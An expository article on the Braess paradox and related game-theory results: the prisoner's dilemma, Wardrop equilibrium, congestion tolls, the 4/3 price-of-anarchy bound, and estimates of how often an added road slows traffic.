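# When extra options leave everyone worse off: the Braess paradox and related cases

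## How an added option can make everyone worse off

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, giving every player one more option can leave them all worse off. The best-known case is the Braess paradox, in which a new road lengthens every driver's trip. Fishing fleets, arms races and advertising may follow the same pattern, though some of these cases are much better documented than others. The pattern is surprising because people usually expect more options to help. Sadler describes this expectation about roads in *Environmental Networks*, a set of MIT lecture slides: "more routes should only help traffic".

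For a person choosing alone, that expectation is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a traveller who must cross a river that has three bridges. One bridge is safe, one carries a 10% chance of death by falling rock, and one carries a 20% chance of a cobra strike. If only the cobra bridge stood, the traveller would face the 20%. Opening the rocky bridge cuts the danger to 10%, and opening the safe bridge removes it. Had the bridges opened in the opposite order, the traveller would have ignored the later ones and lost nothing. In general, let A be the old list of options, let B be a longer list that contains all of A, and let u(x) be the value of option x to the chooser. Then

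max of u over B ≥ max of u over A,

because B still contains the best item in A.

The inequality assumes that the person picks the best option and that the old options keep their values when new ones are added. The second assumption holds for bridges, since rocks fall at the same rate however many bridges there are. Some psychologists report that people tend to choose badly or give up when a list gets long. This tendency, called choice overload, concerns individual psychology and is a separate subject from losses among players who choose without error.

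### Hold and grab

When other people are also choosing, the value of an option depends on what they do, and they have more options too. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, set out the general framework, in which a number of players each have a finite list of options, and each combination of choices gives every player a payoff. A player is anyone or anything that chooses. An option, also called an action or a strategy, is something a player can do. A payoff is a number assigned to an outcome, higher when the player likes the outcome better.

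Suppose two players, Ann and Bob, can only "hold", and each gets 3. Both then gain a second option, "grab". If one grabs and the other holds, the grabber gets 5 and the holder gets 0. If both grab, each gets 1. In the table, the first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob holds | Bob grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

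If Bob holds, Ann gets 5 by grabbing and 3 by holding. If Bob grabs, she gets 1 by grabbing and 0 by holding. Grabbing is therefore her dominant option, meaning it is best for her whatever Bob does. The same is true for Bob, so both grab, and each one's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

Both players grabbing is also the only Nash equilibrium of the larger game, meaning the only set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Both holding is not an equilibrium, since either player could gain 2 by switching. Economists call one outcome Pareto-worse than another when at least one player prefers the other outcome and nobody prefers the first. The fall from 3 to 1 meets a stricter standard, because both players lose.

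The lone-chooser argument applies only when Bob's choice is fixed. Ann then gains 2 from being able to grab if Bob holds, and 1 if he grabs. The inequality covers both of those comparisons, but it doesn't cover Bob's switch from holding to grabbing, which lowers Ann's payoff by 3 if she is holding and by 4 if she is grabbing. Each player gains less from having the new option than they lose when the other player uses it.

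A planner who chose for both players would be in the position of a lone chooser and would lose nothing from the added option. The planner would have both players continue to hold, for a total of 6, because the total would be 5 if one player grabbed and 2 if both did. The added option therefore leaves the best available outcome unchanged but worsens the outcome the players reach when they choose separately.

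### The prisoner's dilemma

The enlarged game is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Whatever the other does, each robber does better by confessing, but both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. A game has this form whenever the temptation to defect alone (T) exceeds the reward for joint cooperation (R), which exceeds the punishment for joint defection (P), which exceeds the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S). In hold and grab, these payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

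In the story of the dilemma, the prosecutor's offer is the added option. Before the offer, neither robber had a deal to take, and both faced the token sentence. The role of the added option is easy to miss because most accounts of the dilemma give the players both options from the start.

The trap remains even when the players understand the game and can talk to each other. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting is the better choice. They may promise each other to cooperate, but a player who expects the other to keep the promise does best by breaking it. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk because nothing enforces them. Moving in turn doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which one prisoner decides first and the other watches. The second would confess after either choice, so the first, expecting this, confesses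 too.

### When more options help, and when they do nothing

A version of the rule for lone choosers still holds in strategic settings. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) sets out how different measures of a two-player game change as players get more options. One measure is the maximin value, the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. More options of one's own never lower it, and more options for the opponent never raise it. In hold and grab, if only Ann can grab, her guarantee rises from 3 to 5 while Bob's falls from 3 to 0. If both can grab, each can guarantee only 1.

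In Nash equilibrium, a player's payoff can rise or fall when either player gains options. Leonardos and Melolidakis illustrate this with the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets a small bonus, usually 2, and the other loses the same amount. Suppose the first player can name only 100. The second names 99 and gets 101, which leaves the first with 97. If the first player can also name 99, the second drops to 98, and the payoffs become 96 for the first and 100 for the second. Each further number added to the first player's list, down to 3, lowers both payoffs by another 1. With the full list, both players name 2 and get 2. Only the first player gained options, but both ended up far worse off because the short list had committed the first player to naming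 100.

Leonardos and Melolidakis call this "an undesired property of the Nash equilibrium", criticising the concept as much as describing the world. They have some grounds for this, because people in experiments on the Traveler's Dilemma do not play the equilibrium and stay close to the outcome that is good for both players. Harmful added options could therefore be an artefact of a bad theory of how people play. Only evidence on whether people who receive such options end up where the equilibrium predicts can settle this.

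*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) includes a proof that adding actions leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged if each new action gives its user a strictly lower payoff than every old action, whatever the other players do. An added option can therefore do harm in equilibrium only if it is worth using for some player against at least some choices by the others, but it need not be dominant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes dilemmas in which defection is dominant from those in which joint defection is merely the only equilibrium, and the players do equally badly in both.

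Adding another option can also undo some of the harm. The same entry discusses an "optional" prisoner's dilemma, in which either player may decline to take part, and both then get a payoff between P and R. If players who can hold or grab may also leave, and both get 2 whenever either leaves, joint grabbing is no longer an equilibrium, because a player facing a grabber prefers 2 to 1. Every equilibrium of the three-option game pays each player 2, halfway between the 1 they get with only hold and grab and the 3 they got before grab was added.

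In a zero-sum game, an added option cannot make both players worse off, because any change that hurts one helps the other. An added option can harm everyone only when the players' interests partly coincide.

### Games with several equilibria

Hold and grab has one equilibrium before the option is added and one after, so "everyone's payoff falls" has a clear meaning. Most games that are not zero-sum have more than one equilibrium, and in those games the meaning depends on which equilibria we compare.

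The game Hi-lo shows the difficulty. Two players each choose "high" or "low". If both choose high, each gets 10; if both choose low, each gets 1; if they differ, each gets 0. Both choosing high is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing low, since a player who expects the other to choose low does best by choosing low too. In a third equilibrium, the players randomise, each choosing high one time in eleven and expecting about 0.91.

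Suppose the players initially have only high available, and someone then adds low. The best equilibrium is still worth 10, but the worst falls from 10 to 0.91. If low is available first and high is added, the best equilibrium rises from 1 to 10, while the worst falls slightly, from 1 to 0.91. Judged by the worst equilibrium, adding high therefore makes the players worse off, even though it lets both earn ten times as much.

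If adding an option makes the best equilibrium worse, players lose even when they coordinate as well as the game allows. A decline in the worst equilibrium means that the option has created a new way to do badly, which players may or may not end up in. The clearest claims of harm don't require choosing between these comparisons, because there is one equilibrium before the change and one after, and every player is worse off in the second. A claim is nearly as strong if every equilibrium after the change is worse for every player than every equilibrium before it. Anyone making a claim that meets neither condition should state which comparison they are using.

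The caution applies to roads as well. In *The Price of Anarchy*, a Harvard lecture, Procaccia (2026) gives a version of the Braess network in which a new link lengthens the trip for 200 travellers from 30 minutes to 40, and specifies that the longer time occurs in "(one) Nash equilibrium".

Adding options can sometimes solve the problem of having several equilibria. In *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) prove that a designer can pick one equilibrium of a game and add options with suitable payoffs so that this equilibrium resists collusion better and is better than all the others by a Pareto criterion, which they relax for some cases. The designer can set the payoffs of every new combination of choices, which a city opening a road can't do.

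### What kinds of evidence there are

Proofs and models can show that, with given payoffs, an added option must hurt everyone in a particular network. They can also establish the most harm it could do across a whole class of networks. They don't establish whether any actual city has those payoffs.

Laboratory experiments get around this by setting the payoffs. A researcher can add one option, change nothing else, and watch what people do. Even so, the results have been hard to interpret from the start. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not always defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash pointed out that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once. A hundred linked rounds are a different game, because each player can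 reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

Road closures have an advantage over laboratory experiments because they involve real drivers making everyday trips. But other changes usually accompany a closure. Transit service, signal timing and the number of trips people make may all change in the same months, so faster traffic after a closure could have several explanations besides the Braess paradox.

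The histories of fishing gear, weapons and credentials cover decades, long enough for a new option to spread through a whole population. They can show that people adopted the option and that results then got worse, but it is hard to separate its effect from everything else that happened. For example, there is no identical North Sea where boats kept the old nets. Automated trading leaves far better records, down to fractions of a second, but they don't show what each firm would have earned if none of its rivals had bought the faster system.

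Experiments with AI agents resemble laboratory work but make it practical to run the same agents through the same network hundreds of times, with and without the extra road. The results hold for the models, instructions and payoffs tested, and a later model may play the same game differently.

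## The Braess paradox worked out in numbers

The theory of congested roads began with an example without numbers. In the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou imagined two roads joining the same two places. Left alone, carts would spread over the roads until both were equally troublesome to drive. Pigou observed that moving a few carts from one road to the other might greatly ease the trip for those left on the first, while adding only slightly to the trouble on the second. A tax on the more crowded road could then improve on the drivers' own choices.

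Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow road that takes 0.06 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it. Even with all 1,000 drivers, the narrow road takes no longer than the wide one, so everyone uses it and every trip takes 60 minutes. If 500 drivers moved to the wide road, their trips would still take 60 minutes, but the other 500 drivers would take 30 minutes, and the average would fall to 45 minutes.

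In *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, McDonald (2013) recounts that Pigou used the roads only as an illustration of his argument that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much. The economist Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the better road would charge a toll that spread the traffic efficiently, and Pigou dropped the example from later editions. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s. Most roads have no private owner who charges for them, so the problem in Pigou's example is common.

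His example shows drivers making poor use of the roads they have, but the new road leaves nobody worse off. If only the wide road existed, every trip would take 60 minutes, and every trip still takes 60 minutes after the narrow road opens.

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess presented the harmful case in a 1968 paper, which Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (2005). He was 29 when a seminar in Münster prompted the work. Nagurney and Boyce report in their *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"* (2005) that he did not know the existing research on traffic and worked out its main concepts himself. His network has four junctions and carries six units of traffic. Adding one connecting road lengthens each trip from 83 units of time to 92. On Ruhr University Bochum's page *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess calls this "not a real paradox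 but only a situation which is counterintuitive" and explains that an equilibrium and an optimum are different things.

### Selfish routing and Wardrop's condition

Both examples assume selfish routing, in which each traveller takes the route that is quickest for them, given the others' routes. In the standard account, which Wardrop gave in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* in 1952, travellers stop switching routes when all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route would be quicker for a single vehicle. Traffic in this state is in Wardrop equilibrium.

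Verbree and Cherukuri (2023), in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*, write the condition formally. Let f be a pattern of traffic and C(p, f) the time that route p takes under that pattern. Then f is an equilibrium if, for every route p that carries any traffic,

C(p, f) ≤ C(r, f) for every route r.

A Wardrop equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for a crowd so large that one driver has a negligible effect on travel times. A network can have more than one, but they all give the same travel times when the time on each link is constant or rises linearly with traffic, as in all the examples here. Comparing travel times before and after a new road therefore gives a single answer.

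Wardrop thought his condition "quite a likely one in practice", because traffic should settle into a state in which no driver can save time by switching routes. He admitted that drivers also care about comfort and the state of the road, but left these out because they were hard to model. He compared this condition with a second criterion, that the average journey time should be as low as possible, on a made-up example with three routes, and the difference was small. Braess found that the first criterion can produce a worse result on a larger network than on a smaller one.

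### Four thousand drivers

*Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*, a textbook chapter by Easley and Kleinberg (2012), uses a version with easier arithmetic. Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either town A or town B. Each route has one narrow link and one wide one. The narrow links run from Start to A and from B to End, and each takes x/100 minutes when x drivers use it. The wide links run from Start to B and from A to End, and each takes 45 minutes however many drivers use it.

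With only these roads, the drivers split evenly between the two routes. If one route had more drivers, its narrow link would be slower, and some of them would switch. Each narrow link therefore carries 2,000 drivers and takes 20 minutes, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now a shortcut opens from A to B with a travel time of effectively zero. A driver can take the narrow link to A, cross to B, and take the other narrow link to End. The first driver to try this takes about 40 minutes and saves 25. Others follow, and once all 4,000 drivers use the shortcut, each narrow link takes 40 minutes and every trip takes 80.

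No driver has a reason to return to an old route. The trip would take 85 minutes, with 40 on a narrow link and 45 on a wide one. Heidelberg University's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* gives the same total. The network is a prisoner's dilemma with 4,000 players, in which the shortcut is the dominant option. With 4,000 drivers on the road, a narrow link can never take more than 40 minutes, so replacing a 45-minute link with a narrow one saves time whatever the other drivers do.

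A planner who could assign routes would still send a few drivers over the new road. The average time is lowest when 500 drivers take the shortcut and 1,750 take each of the old routes. Each narrow link then carries 2,250 drivers and takes 22.5 minutes. The 500 arrive in 45 minutes and the rest in 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. This saves an average of only about 20 seconds per driver compared with having no shortcut, and it lengthens most trips to make a few much shorter. A planner who wanted to keep the slowest trip as short as possible, the measure Braess preferred, would leave the shortcut empty.

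### How the result changes with traffic

Whether the shortcut does harm depends on how many people are driving. Let D be the number of drivers. Without the shortcut, half of them take each route, and a trip takes

D/200 + 45 minutes.

If the shortcut is open and D is at most 4,500, a narrow link takes no more than 45 minutes even when everyone uses it. Everyone therefore takes both narrow links, and a trip takes 2 × D/100 = D/50 minutes. Without the shortcut, a trip takes D/200 + 45 minutes. The two times are equal at D = 3,000, so the shortcut saves time below 3,000 drivers and adds time between 3,000 and 4,500.

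If D is between 4,500 and 9,000, each narrow link would take more than 45 minutes if everyone used both, so some drivers return to the old routes. This continues until each narrow link carries 4,500 drivers and takes 45 minutes, and every route takes 90 minutes. Shortcut drivers use both narrow links, while the others use one. The two links carry 9,000 drivers in total, counting shortcut drivers twice, so 9,000 − D drivers take the shortcut.

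At 9,000 drivers that number reaches zero. From there on, the narrow links take at least 45 minutes even when traffic divides evenly between the old routes, so the shortcut no longer saves anyone time. No one uses it, and trips take D/200 + 45 minutes, as they would without it.

| Drivers | Trip without shortcut (minutes) | Trip with shortcut (minutes) | Drivers using shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
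| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 | 4,000 |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 | 4,500 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 | 3,000 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

The loss is greatest at 4,500 drivers, where the shortcut adds 22.5 minutes to every trip, making it take 4/3 as long. Pigou's two roads gave the same ratio between the hour that drivers spend and the 45 minutes they could average. This ratio is at most 4/3 in any network whose travel times rise linearly with traffic.

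As traffic doubles from 4,500 to 9,000 drivers, no one's trip gets longer, because each extra driver pushes one other driver off the shortcut. The shortcut is no longer dominant in this range, because a driver prefers it only if enough others stay off it. At equilibrium, though, everyone's trip is still longer than it would be without the shortcut.

Braess's own network behaves in much the same way. He calculated travel times for 2, 6 and 20 units of traffic. At 2, everyone uses the connecting road and takes 52 units of time instead of 61. At 20, nobody uses it. Pas and Principio (1997), cited in Nagurney and Nagurney's *The Braess Paradox* (2020), found that the road slows travel only when traffic is between 2.58 and 8.89 units. Verbree and Cherukuri prove more generally that, in networks with one origin, one destination and travel times that are linear in traffic, any route that slows travel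 at one level of traffic must speed it up at some lower level. Whether a planner would want to close such a road may therefore depend on the time of day they study it.

These calculations treat the number of drivers as fixed. If slow trips keep some people at home, a new road can change both how long each trip takes and how many trips people make, and it becomes less clear what counts as everyone being worse off. Nagurney and Nagurney describe an extreme example from Hallefjord and colleagues (1994), in which a new link makes trips take longer while fewer people travel.

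### The delay each driver adds

The lost time comes from the delay that drivers who switch to the shortcut cause for others. Suppose there are 4,000 drivers and each narrow link currently carries n of them. A driver who switches from an old route to the shortcut replaces a 45-minute wide link with a second narrow link that takes n/100 minutes, saving 45 − n/100 minutes. But the extra car also slows each of the n drivers already on that narrow link by a hundredth of a minute, adding n/100 minutes to their combined travel time.

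When the shortcut first opens, n is 2,000. The first driver to switch saves about 25 minutes and delays the others by a combined 20 minutes or so, so total travel time falls. As more drivers switch, the saving shrinks and the delay to others grows. The two are equal, at 22.5 minutes, when n reaches 2,250. This is the planner's best flow, with 500 drivers on the shortcut. Each further switch adds more to other drivers' travel time than it saves the driver who switches.

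Drivers keep switching anyway, because they compare only their own times. The last one to switch saves 5 minutes, going from 85 to 80, but adds about 40 minutes in total to the other 3,999 drivers' trips. Each of them loses only about half a second, so nobody would notice who caused it. Economists call harm that one person's choice imposes on others an externality.

The same comparison explains why the harm disappears in heavy traffic. Drivers stop moving to the shortcut when n reaches 4,500, because a narrow link then takes as long as a wide one. With 9,000 or more drivers, each narrow link carries at least 4,500 before anyone uses the shortcut, so nobody gains by taking it.

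### Why adjusting one driver at a time does not help

Drivers who change routes one at a time, each looking for a quicker trip, can't return to the old pattern, even if they notice their trips getting longer. The argument uses a potential function, a single number for the whole network that falls every time a driver switches to a quicker route.

The potential is a total over all the links. Each link contributes the sum of the travel times its drivers would find on joining if they joined one by one. This sum is 0.01 + 0.02 + ... + x/100 for a narrow link with x drivers, and 45x for a wide one.

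When one driver changes routes, the sum for each link the driver leaves loses its last term, which is the time the driver was spending there. The sum for each link the driver joins gains a term equal to the time the driver will now spend there. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's trip time. If drivers switch only when it shortens their own trips, every switch lowers the potential. There are finitely many ways to assign 4,000 drivers to three routes, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

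For 4,000 drivers, the figures are:

| | Potential (minutes) | Total travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, shortcut unused | 220,020 | 260,000 |
| Everyone on the shortcut | 160,040 | 320,000 |

As drivers move to the shortcut, the potential falls by more than a quarter, but their total driving time rises by 60,000 minutes. They differ because the potential includes each driver's travel time on a link as it was when they joined, without the delay added by later drivers. Drivers who switch to save themselves time therefore reduce the potential, but they can still increase the total driving time.

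The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that the argument works for every congestion game. In these games, as defined in a University of Edinburgh lecture, each player chooses a set of resources, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. Five years earlier, Braess had used a continuous version of the argument to prove that his networks have equilibria. He also noted that the method requires each driver to delay the others as much as they delay that driver, but a truck may slow a car more than the car slows the truck.

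The argument also depends on drivers switching one at a time. Suppose 6,000 drivers all take the shortcut. Each trip takes 120 minutes, while either old route would take 105. If everyone went back to the old routes the next morning and split evenly between them, trips would take 75 minutes, but the shortcut would take only 60, so the morning after that they might all return to it. With 4,000 drivers, this switching back and forth cannot happen because the shortcut is always quicker.

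### A toll equal to the delay

A toll can make drivers take account of the delay they cause others. McDonald traces the general formula to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1956). The toll on a link equals the extra time that one more driver adds for each user, multiplied by the number of users. On Pigou's narrow road, each driver adds 0.06 minutes for everyone else. At the best flow of 500 drivers, the toll is 0.06 × 500 = 30 minutes, converted into the money a driver would pay to save that time, assuming all drivers value their time equally. Counting the toll as time, both roads then take 60 minutes, so 500 drivers can stay on each.

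In the network with 4,000 drivers, each narrow link carries 2,250 drivers at the best flow, so its toll is 2,250/100 = 22.5 minutes. The wide links and the shortcut have no toll because an extra driver slows nobody there. Driving time plus tolls totals 90 minutes on both an old route (67.5 + 22.5) and the shortcut route (45 + 45). No driver can gain by switching, so the selfish equilibrium is now the planner's best flow. Nagurney and Nagurney likewise set tolls for Braess's original network, with 30 on each of the two links where delay rises steeply with traffic, 3 on each of the two where it rises gently, and zero on the connecting road.

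For the drivers, though, 90 is worse than the 80 minutes they spent before the tolls. They benefit only if they get the toll money back. If the road authority divided it equally among them, the average cost would fall to the 64.7 minutes they spend driving.

A simpler toll has the same effect on traffic. Every route includes at least one narrow link, so the authority can take 22.5 minutes off the toll on every route, leaving a 22.5-minute toll on the shortcut alone. Each driver's travel time plus any toll then comes to 67.5 minutes. That is much better than 80, but slightly worse than the 65 they had before the shortcut existed, unless they share the revenue. A toll of 25 minutes would empty the shortcut and bring back the 65-minute trips.

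Knight's solution of leaving the toll to a private owner works for Pigou's narrow road, where the owner earns most by charging the efficient toll of 30 minutes. It does not work when someone owns only the shortcut. With 4,000 drivers, that owner earns most by charging 12.5 minutes. At that toll, 2,500 drivers use the shortcut, and every driver's travel time plus any toll comes to 77.5 minutes. The delay occurs on the narrow links at either end of the shortcut, and the owner loses nothing directly when those links slow down.

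## How large and how common the loss can be

At its worst, the shortcut in the 4,000-driver network made every trip 4/3 as long. No added road can lengthen trips by a larger factor if everyone travels between the same two places and the time on each link is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. This limit follows from a theorem in Roughgarden and Tardos's *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) about the price of anarchy, which is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total a planner could achieve. With linear travel times like these, the ratio never exceeds 4/3.

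The 4/3 bound also limits the loss from the Braess paradox. A planner can always leave a new road empty, so the planner's best total travel time on the larger network is no higher than the drivers' total on the old one. After the road opens, selfish drivers' total is at most 4/3 of the planner's best, and so at most 4/3 of what it was before.

### Why the limit is 4/3

Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, gives a short proof. Suppose traffic is in equilibrium and the travel time on every link is frozen at its current value. Every driver is already on a quickest route, so at these frozen times no other traffic pattern, including the planner's, could have a lower total travel time.

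In reality, the planner's pattern costs less than the frozen times suggest, because links with less traffic speed up. Suppose a link takes ax + b minutes with x drivers on it. It carries x drivers in equilibrium and y under the planner. The frozen time overstates the planner's total on that link by

y(ax + b) − y(ay + b) = ay(x − y).

This is largest when y is half of x, where it equals ax²/4. That is at most a quarter of x(ax + b), the total time drivers spend on the link in equilibrium. Let E be the equilibrium total for the whole network and P the planner's total. Adding up the links gives

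E ≤ P + E/4, and therefore E ≤ (4/3)P.

Pigou's two roads reach the limit exactly, since the planner there halves the traffic on the narrow road.

### Steeper delays and larger networks

Delays on real roads often rise faster than linearly. Transport engineers commonly use formulas in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, and Roughgarden puts the highest possible price of anarchy for these formulas at about 2.15. On the four-node network, suppose each narrow link takes x⁴ hours when a share x of the traffic uses it, and each wide link takes one hour. Without the shortcut, half the traffic uses each narrow link, and a trip takes just under 64 minutes. With the shortcut, everyone uses both narrow links, and a trip takes two hours, or 1.88 times as long.

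Raising the power further brings the factor closer to 2, the upper limit for opening one link when all traffic has the same origin and destination. Opening k links can multiply travel time by at most k + 1. In a network with n junctions, the largest possible factor is n/2, rounded down.

Roughgarden constructs networks that reach these limits. In one with eight junctions, three units of traffic divide equally among four routes, and each trip takes 1 unit of time. Opening three links with zero travel time draws all the traffic onto three routes, and each trip then takes 4 units. On the links that cause the delay, travel time rises from zero to 1, 2 or 3 units when traffic increases by a third, from three-quarters of a unit to a full unit. Larger versions need an even sharper rise. These networks prove that severe losses are possible, but they are not realistic models of roads.

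The limits also fail when travellers don't all share the same start and destination. Roughgarden describes networks with two streams of traffic, where the travel time is 0 for one stream and 1 for the other. Adding a single link raises these times to roughly two consecutive Fibonacci numbers, which grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, however steeply delays rise with traffic, selfish drivers spend no more time in total than twice as many drivers would if a planner routed them to minimize total time. Opening a road therefore can't make 4,000 drivers spend more time in total than 8,000 would have spent on the old network.

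### Finding the roads to close

A planner can test one proposed road in a model fairly easily by using standard methods to compute the equilibrium with and without it. Choosing which of many existing roads to close is much harder, because fifty candidate roads give more than a thousand trillion combinations, and a road that does harm in one may be useful in another.

Roughgarden shows that this search is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also provide fast methods for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. With linear travel times, if a planner closes nothing, trips are at most 4/3 as long as they would be under the best closures. Unless most computer scientists are wrong about those problems, no fast method can guarantee a better ratio.

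The proof starts from another hard problem, that of deciding whether two paths in a network of one-way links can connect two given pairs of points without meeting. Roughgarden adds a few congested roads around such a network. If the separate paths exist, closing the right roads cuts every trip to 1.5 units of time; otherwise, no closures bring the time below 2. A fast method for reliably telling paradox-free networks from those with the full 4/3 loss would therefore solve the path problem.

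Fotakis, Kaporis and colleagues (2012), in *On the Hardness of Network Design for Bottleneck Routing Games*, reach a similar result for networks in which each user tries to minimise the delay on the worst link of the route instead of the total delay over all its links. These proofs concern the hardest cases, and a particular city's network may be much easier to analyse.

### Estimates of how common the paradox is

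Estimates of how often the paradox occurs range from a few per cent to near certainty. In *The prevalence of Braess' paradox*, Steinberg and Zangwill (1983) derived conditions under which a new route increases travel times in a general network. They concluded that, under assumptions they considered reasonable, the paradox is "about as likely to occur as not occur".

In 2006, Valiant and Roughgarden studied large networks with random links and random linear travel times. They proved that such a network, with enough junctions, almost certainly has a level of traffic at which closing some links would shorten trips by a constant factor.

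In *Braess's Paradox in Expanders*, Chung, Young and Zhao extended this to a wide class of expanders, networks in which every group of junctions has many neighbours outside the group. Their proof allows curved as well as linear delay functions. An expander has so many paths through its middle that traffic crosses it in almost no time, and delays build up on the links near the origin and destination. The middle acts like the zero-delay shortcut in the four-node network. Closing links to split the middle into separate parts restores something like the two original routes.

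Chung and colleagues conclude that the paradox is "anything but rare" and can occur in networks people use every day. Their examples of real expanders include the internet and the power grid, but not roads. Street networks are usually poor expanders, since closing a few bridges can cut a city in two.

Zverovich (2018), in *The Likelihood of Braess' Paradox in Traffic Networks*, found much lower figures for the four-node network. He randomly drew each link's travel time when empty and the delay each extra driver adds, then counted how often the shortcut did harm at any level of traffic. It did so in 6% of cases when both quantities followed an Erlang-2 distribution, in which most values are moderate and a few are large. His statistical tests suggested that such distributions fit British motorways and main roads reasonably well.

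How often the paradox occurs depends heavily on how much the empty-road times vary. The rate was about 5% when the times were uniformly distributed, 9% or 10% when they were exponentially distributed, and 14% for an extremely skewed distribution that Zverovich considers unusual for roads. It fell to about 0.002% when the times were nearly equal. The shortcut route has three links and the old routes have two, so the shortcut is rarely worth taking if all links take about the same time when empty.

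Zverovich gives exact conditions for the paradox. The product of the delays per driver must be larger for the two links that the shortcut connects than for the other two, which happens in half of all random draws. The shortcut must also give drivers a quicker way around at least one of the old direct links when the roads are empty. If it does so for both, the delay comparison alone determines whether the paradox occurs.

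### Why the estimates differ, and why none applies to cities

Zverovich and Avineri (2012), in *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network*, cited the two earlier results as evidence that the paradox is widespread. Six years later, Zverovich, writing alone, found it fairly unlikely. Both conclusions can be right because they measure different things. The 6% is the chance that one particular link does harm in a network of four junctions. Valiant and Roughgarden count harm from any set of links in a huge network, at whatever level of traffic causes it.

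If a city had fifty places where a link might do harm, each with an independent 6% chance, the chance of at least one harmful link would be about 95%. Real links are not independent, but the calculation shows how a network can be almost certain to contain a harmful link even when the rate per link is low. Steinberg and Zangwill's even odds apply to a new route in a general network under their own assumptions, so they need not match the rate among random four-node networks.

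These figures don't measure the share of planned roads that would slow a city down. Engineers choose roads they expect to save time, and a city's traffic may lie outside the harmful range. Random draws also don't account for geography. If all roads were straight and equally fast when empty, the direct link from A to End could never take longer than going through B, and the direct link from Start to B could never take longer than going through A. The shortcut would be harmless by Zverovich's conditions. Harm requires something like a fast link beside slow or winding roads, which cities have, but not in the proportions of a random draw. Estimates for actual cities have to use their measured road networks.

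### Networks and choices that are immune

Some networks can't produce the paradox whatever their travel times. Milchtaich (2006), in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, identified them for identical travellers who share one origin and one destination, on roads open in both directions. They are the series-parallel networks, which can be built from single links by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. Every other network contains the four-node network and produces the paradox for some choice of travel times.

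City streets rarely pass this test. Even two square blocks side by side form the four-node network when drivers travel between opposite corners of the pair, with the street between the blocks as the shortcut.

An equilibrium can be inefficient even where the paradox cannot occur. In one of Milchtaich's examples, visitors to a seaside town choose between two beaches on Saturday and again on Sunday. When a share x of them goes to the North Beach, crowding causes each an inconvenience of 2x. The South Beach is longer but farther away, and the inconvenience there is 2 + x. In equilibrium, everyone goes north on both days, for a total inconvenience of 4 each. If half went south on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, each person's total would fall to 3.5. Closing a beach can't achieve this. Without the North Beach, each person's inconvenience would be 3 a day, or 6 for the weekend.

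Milchtaich finds that when travellers are not identical but weigh costs differently, only a smaller class of networks is safe, in which every route has a link that no other route uses. The beach network is not in this class because each of its links belongs to two routes.

In *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox*, Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues (2017) extended the analysis from roads to any situation in which people choose sets of shared resources. They found that improving or adding a resource leaves nobody worse off if each person's allowed sets form the bases of a matroid. In a matroid, for any two allowed sets, a person can swap any resource found only in the first for some resource found only in the second and still have an allowed set.

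Choosing a checkout line is the simplest case, because each option is a single line. Suppose 90 customers divide evenly between two checkouts and each customer adds a minute to the wait, so everyone waits 45 minutes. A third checkout cuts the wait to 30 minutes, since every customer who joins the new line leaves an old one. Drivers who take the Braess shortcut, by contrast, replace one wide link with both the shortcut and a second narrow link, where they delay other drivers.

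Fujishige and colleagues also prove a converse for two or more groups of users. If even one group's choices lack the matroid structure, the groups' choices can overlap so that, with suitable costs, an improvement hurts at least one user, though not necessarily all of them.

### Learning about an existing road

Drivers who learn of additional existing routes can also end up with longer trips than before. Daron Acemoglu and co-authors call this the informational Braess paradox in *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016).

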